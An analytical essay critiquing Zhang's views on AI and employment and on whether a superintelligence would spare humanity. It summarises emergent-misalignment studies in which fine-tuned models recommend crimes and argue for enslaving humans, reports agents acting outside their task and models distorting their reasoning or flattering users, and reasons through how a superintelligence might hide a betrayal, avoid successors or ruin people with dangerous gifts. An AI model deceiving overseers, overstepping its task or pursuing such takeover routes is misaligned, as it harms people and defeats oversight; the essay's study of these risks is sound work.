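If employers were already replacing workers at the rate that Zhang's costs imply, the employment figures would clearly show it. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month. Companies' explanations are unreliable, since a company may blame AI to avoid admitting to weak sales, or hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. Still, the true number would have to be many times higher to resemble what Zhang predicts. Goldman does see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

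Layoff figures don't include people whom companies never hired. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*, puts American white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that companies didn't make and names AI as a possible cause.

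The timing makes it doubtful that AI was the main cause, at least at first. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a few weeks old, and even in October 2025 agents were failing at 97.5% of the freelance projects. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing had become much more expensive. But AI could have reduced hiring without doing anybody's whole job, if it let a team of five do the work of six, or if managers postponed hiring because they expected better models. This kind of loss falls mainly on people looking for a first job, and Zhang's argument about the pace of change is also most convincing for them.

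Workers may get more warning than Zhang expects. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 assessments by experienced workers of how models handled over 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. Abilities mostly improved continuously and across many tasks together, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few tasks. Such a gradual, broad rise gives workers time to notice, but it also leaves them fewer occupations to move into, because neighbouring ones are changing as well.

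### Longer and shorter chains of production

Zhang thinks that technology lengthened chains of production until about 1970 and has shortened them since. The car, for example, needed steelworks, tyre factories, roads and filling stations, all of which employed people. A music download, by contrast, does away with the pressing plant, the delivery van and the record shop. People who worry about machines taking jobs are usually told that earlier technologies created more work than they destroyed. That reassurance no longer applies if AI goes on shortening the chains.

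Taken literally, the second half is wrong. Container shipping and cheap communications made production chains much longer after 1970, and a smartphone contains parts from dozens of countries. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people left farms to work in those chains. Employment also grew in the United States, which led in computing and now has more than twice as many jobs as in 1970, many of them in fields such as health care. AI also depends on a long production chain, from mines to chip factories to power stations. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in construction connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend.

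A narrower version of Zhang's claim has better support. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2019 that in the United States, between 1947 and 1987, new tasks for workers roughly made up for the tasks that machines took over. Over the following thirty years, machines took over tasks faster and new tasks for workers appeared more slowly. So the balance between the work that technology removes and the work it adds did shift, but somewhat later than Zhang says. Employment still grew because the population grew and people spent more on services. Whether it keeps growing depends on how much of the new work machines can also do. Zhang has a point here, because language models may well be able to do many of the office jobs they create, whereas cars couldn't do the filling station jobs that they created.

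Zhang's remedy is universal basic jobs, which would guarantee everybody work, whereas universal basic income would guarantee money. Some evidence suggests that work gives people things that money doesn't. When the textile mill at Marienthal in Austria closed around 1930, sociologists found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books, although they had more time to read. In 2020 the same community, Gramatneusiedl, began offering a job to everybody who had been out of work for more than a year. An evaluation by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained social contact, a structure to the day and a sense of being useful, as well as income.

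Those gains may not hold in the world Zhang predicts. The people in Gramatneusiedl were doing work that needed a person. If a machine could do a guaranteed job for 0.2 yuan, the worker would know it, and the job would in effect be a basic income paid on condition of attendance. The proposal therefore works best for jobs in which a person's presence is part of the service, such as keeping an old man company, and someone would have to determine whether there are enough of those jobs.

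## Models trained on human writing and the proposed civilization contract

If machines take over most paid work, people will depend on systems that no longer need them. Zhang still expects a superintelligence to treat people tolerably, partly because language models learned from human writing and partly because of his proposed civilization contract, a bargain between successive generations of machines.

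### Neither alien nor dragon

Zhang rejects two popular pictures of a hostile superintelligence. One, the alien, comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which the universe is full of civilizations hiding from one another. All of them want to survive, and none can tell whether a stranger is friendly or whether the stranger trusts them. A weak civilization may also suddenly overtake a strong one, so the safest policy is to destroy any civilization you find.

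The dragon comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. It stands for a power that people create and can't control. Yudkowsky argues that such a machine needn't hate people to harm them, because it would use up what they need while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them.

Zhang thinks a language model is neither an alien nor a dragon, because it learned from Buddha, Confucius and Plato, as people do. If it turned harmful, he thinks the cause would probably lie in human wisdom itself.

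This is a good answer to Liu. The character in the novel who works out the dark forest theory also explains why it doesn't apply on Earth, where people belong to one species, live close together and have similar cultures, so they can talk before suspicion builds up. Our relationship with a machine trained on a large part of human writing is closer to that than to our relationship with a civilization around a distant star. But talking helps only if each side has some reason to believe the other.

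It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky because of the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine could understand a moral teaching without having the goal of following it. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine could memorize Confucius and use that knowledge to work out how to persuade a Confucian official to give it more steel.

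Still, Zhang is making a claim about what is likely, while the thesis concerns what is possible. A machine with inhuman goals could exist even if training on human writing tends to produce other kinds. Experiments on language models can provide some evidence of what such training tends to produce.

### Training models on bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, although "emergent" here has little to do with Zhang's theory of scale.

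In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A user who needed money quickly asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ideas, and it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

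*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is useful for testing Zhang's argument. The researchers took four smaller models and fine-tuned separate copies on harmful or sound answers in medicine, law and security, with 5,400 examples in each set. The harmful answers were subtle, because the data's creators had filtered out the obvious ones. The researchers then asked every copy eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and had another language model grade the replies. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% (one reply in 240) for those trained on sound answers.

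Both copies of each model had learned from the same human writing before the experiment began, so that writing can't explain why only one copy turned harmful. The difference came from a few thousand examples that somebody chose. If a company's superintelligence went wrong after careless training, blaming human wisdom would understate the company's responsibility.

But the bad behaviour did seem to draw on human material. Wang and colleagues found several features in GPT-4o, meaning patterns of activity that track some property of a text, that became more active after the harmful training. The one with the strongest effect responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed the bad behaviour. Many of the other important features concerned sarcasm or fiction.

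The OpenAI team suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. If it then has to give bad advice, it can easily do so by playing a character who would give such advice, and it takes on the character's other habits too. This supports Zhang's view that the harm has a human source, though "human wisdom" is an odd name for that source. Removing the trashy fiction wouldn't remove every villain, since Plato's *Republic* includes Thrasymachus, who argues that justice is whatever benefits the stronger.

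Vetter and colleagues then tested whether human writing alone could cause the effect. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features, and found many villains, stories of domination and mocking opinion pieces near the top. They fine-tuned models on documents of this kind. The highest rate of misaligned replies was 4.58%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. When they instead fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, the rate rose to about 10% and the replies stayed mostly coherent. Questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of about 4% in the same model.

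So the subject matter contributed, but training on text about villains wasn't enough. The harmful material had to appear as answers to a user's questions, or perhaps in a machine's phrasing, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show where the features originally came from, because the models' training data is undisclosed and the researchers had to use a substitute.

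These results don't show that ordinary training produces malicious models, because the experimenters used bad examples on purpose and eight questions are a narrow test of character. The damage was also easy to undo, as Wang and colleagues brought the model trained on insecure code down to 0.1% misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. That is encouraging for Zhang, since the decent character was evidently still there. But a few days of coding, whether sloppy or careful, wouldn't change whether a person recommends robbing a bank. A model may have learned from the same books as we did without holding its values nearly as firmly.

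### Pachocki's alien mind

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the word "alien", which Zhang rejects. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than ours, mostly a simple optimization step repeated with an enormous amount of computing power. We therefore can't assume that it follows human principles or applies them to new situations as a person would.

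His example is a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. A person who understood the reason for the rule would probably have seen that it also applied to the other actions.

Pachocki also discusses a practical method close to Zhang's hope, in which developers try to make a model draw on the better part of the human writing it has learned from. Later training may undo this. If developers push a model hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its decent-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves them. People do this too, so it is weak evidence that the model has an alien mind.

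Zhang and Pachocki disagree less than they appear to, because Zhang is discussing what the models learned from, while Pachocki is discussing how they learned and what happens when training continues. The fine-tuning experiments support Pachocki on how easily later training can change a model's character. They also partly support Zhang, because the character that appeared was a stock villain rather than one of Liu's aliens.

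In the concept of algorithmic judgment, Zhang also treats machines as a neutral reflection of how people behave. Zhang's example is recommendation algorithms, not language models. These algorithms choose what to show people based on what they and others have clicked on or watched. Their neutrality is doubtful, because a company decides whether they should maximize viewing time, sales or something else. "Neutral" describes language models even less well, since their developers deliberately train them to behave better than much of the text they learned from.

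### The civilization contract

Zhang's second reason for hope doesn't require the machine to have a good character. It runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence 1.0 will have a more capable successor, 2.0.
2. 2.0 will be able to detect tampering with the record of the past.
3. 2.0 will distrust a predecessor that betrayed its makers.
4. 1.0 wants to survive.
5. So 1.0 will spare humans.

Zhang calls the record on which this depends the time sequence. It shows which intelligence came first and how each one treated its predecessor.

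Economists have studied similar bargains among people. Jacques Crémer (1986) considered an organization whose members join and retire at different times. Members about to retire can slack, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Younger members keep working because their colleagues would otherwise stop cooperating with them. Michihiro Kandori (1992) showed that overlapping generations can sustain many kinds of cooperation if they overlap for long enough and care enough about the future. But cooperation lasts in these models only if those who come later have reason to punish anyone who breaks the rules.

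A small calculation shows what this means for 1.0. Let c be the cost of sparing humans, such as the land and energy that they use. Let V be the value to 1.0 of surviving under 2.0. If p is the chance that 2.0 spares a predecessor that spared humans, and q is the chance that it spares one that didn't, then sparing humans pays when

(p − q) × V > c

If survival is worth ten times what 1.0 gives up by behaving well, good behavior is worthwhile only when p exceeds q by more than ten percentage points. The contract therefore requires 2.0's decision to spare 1.0 to depend on how 1.0 has behaved. If 2.0 would spare everybody or nobody regardless, 1.0 has no reason to behave well.

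It's not obvious why 2.0 would be like that. Distrust matters only if 1.0 can still do harm, and 1.0 may be no more dangerous to its successor than an old chess computer is to us. If 1.0 is still dangerous, 2.0 might destroy it however well 1.0 treated people. In Crémer's organization, the members need one another's work. Zhang would have to explain what 2.0 needs from 1.0 that it can't take by force or make for itself.

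One possible answer is that 2.0 also expects a successor and wants to show 3.0 a good record. In that case, 3.0 has to be able to tell a just punishment from a betrayal, or 2.0 would endanger itself by punishing 1.0. The series also can't have a known end. A generation that knew it was the last would have no successor to fear, so its predecessor couldn't count on a reward for good behaviour, and the same reasoning works backwards to 1.0.

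The claim about tampering is partly technical. Since the 1990s, people have been able to publish a short digital fingerprint of a file so anyone can later check whether the file has changed, but the fingerprint can't show that the file was originally true or complete. 1.0 would also probably help build 2.0, and could choose what 2.0 learned from. Killing eight billion people would still be hard to conceal, because the empty cities would remain. A policy that slowly lowered the birth rate would be much easier to disguise.

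Zhang's argument can hold even if 2.0 might miss a betrayal. In the example above, an 11% chance of detection would be enough if 2.0 always punished the betrayals it discovered and otherwise spared its predecessor. But if there is only a one-in-five chance that 2.0 cares about betrayal, even a 40% chance of detection lowers 1.0's chance of survival by eight percentage points, which isn't enough. A 2.0 that could see through any forgery might also be able to examine 1.0's internal workings directly, and would then have little need for a historical record to decide whether 1.0 was trustworthy.

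1.0 might also make sure it never has a successor. New models now appear every few months because people build them and companies compete. A superintelligence that feared 2.0 could refuse to build it and stop others from doing so, or it could improve itself while keeping the same goals. Either might take less effort than sparing humans forever. The contract is therefore more plausible in a world with several superintelligences, none of which can stop the others from building something better.

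Bostrom's work gives some support to the idea that 1.0 would want to survive. In the paper that set out the orthogonality thesis, he argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep existing, because it can't pursue the goal after somebody switches it off. But survival is then only a means to the goal. If 2.0 has the same goal and is better at achieving it, 1.0 may lose nothing it cares about by being replaced, in which case the threat wouldn't deter it.

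Even if every premise held, the conclusion would give people little protection, because a machine that kept ten thousand humans in a pleasant reserve could argue that it had spared humanity.

### Claude's agreement

At the end of 2024, Zhang presented the contract to Claude. Claude couldn't refute it, but then conceded that it couldn't prove that it was hiding nothing from him.

Claude's failure to refute the argument is weak evidence that the argument is right. Training on human feedback can teach a chatbot to flatter, because people tend to like being agreed with. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that an early version, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged a correct answer. Zhang spoke to a later and better model, but it may still have been too ready to agree.

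A model's agreement also can't show how it or a later machine would act. Suppose an honest model would accept the contract nine times out of ten, and a model with hidden plans would accept just as often to seem harmless. Acceptance would then not change the odds that the model is deceptive. Claude also couldn't make promises for a superintelligence that didn't exist.

The concession is less sinister than it sounds, because people can't prove that they are hiding nothing either, and an honest answer from a model ought to acknowledge the same limit. A model may also be unable to report accurately on what goes on inside it.

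Looking inside a model is a better test than asking it questions. Wang and colleagues found that when only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature linked to toxic characters became clearly more active, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Reading a model's written reasoning can also help, but Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing that reasoning down.

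### Ruin by gifts of technology

Zhang found a serious flaw in the contract without Claude's help. A superintelligence could ruin humans without attacking anybody, by giving them technology they can't manage. The time sequence would then show a generous machine whose makers had destroyed themselves. Zhang concludes that the contract needs repair.

This kind of ruin has happened in human history, usually without anyone plotting it. In the early nineteenth century, European traders sold muskets to Māori in New Zealand. Groups with muskets attacked groups that had few or none, rivals hurried to buy their own, and perhaps 20,000 people died in the wars that followed. A complete and honest record of the trade would show that both sides traded willingly. A superintelligence could offer something far more dangerous, such as a cheap method, meant for making vaccines, that could also be used to design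 viruses.

The flaw is more serious than a gap in the wording, because 2.0 could misjudge 1.0 even with a perfect record of events. To tell a malicious gift from a careless or kind one, 2.0 would need to know what 1.0 expected to happen. If 2.0 judged only by results, it would hold 1.0 responsible for every disaster that people brought on themselves. 1.0 would then have good reason to keep anything dangerous away from people, which might include most new technology and much of their freedom.

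A more promising fix would be to treat 1.0 like a pharmacist, who may hand over dangerous drugs but has to check the prescription and explain the dose. It would have a duty to withhold a technology until people had shown they could handle it. But somebody would have to decide when they had, and 1.0 would know more about the technology than anyone checking.
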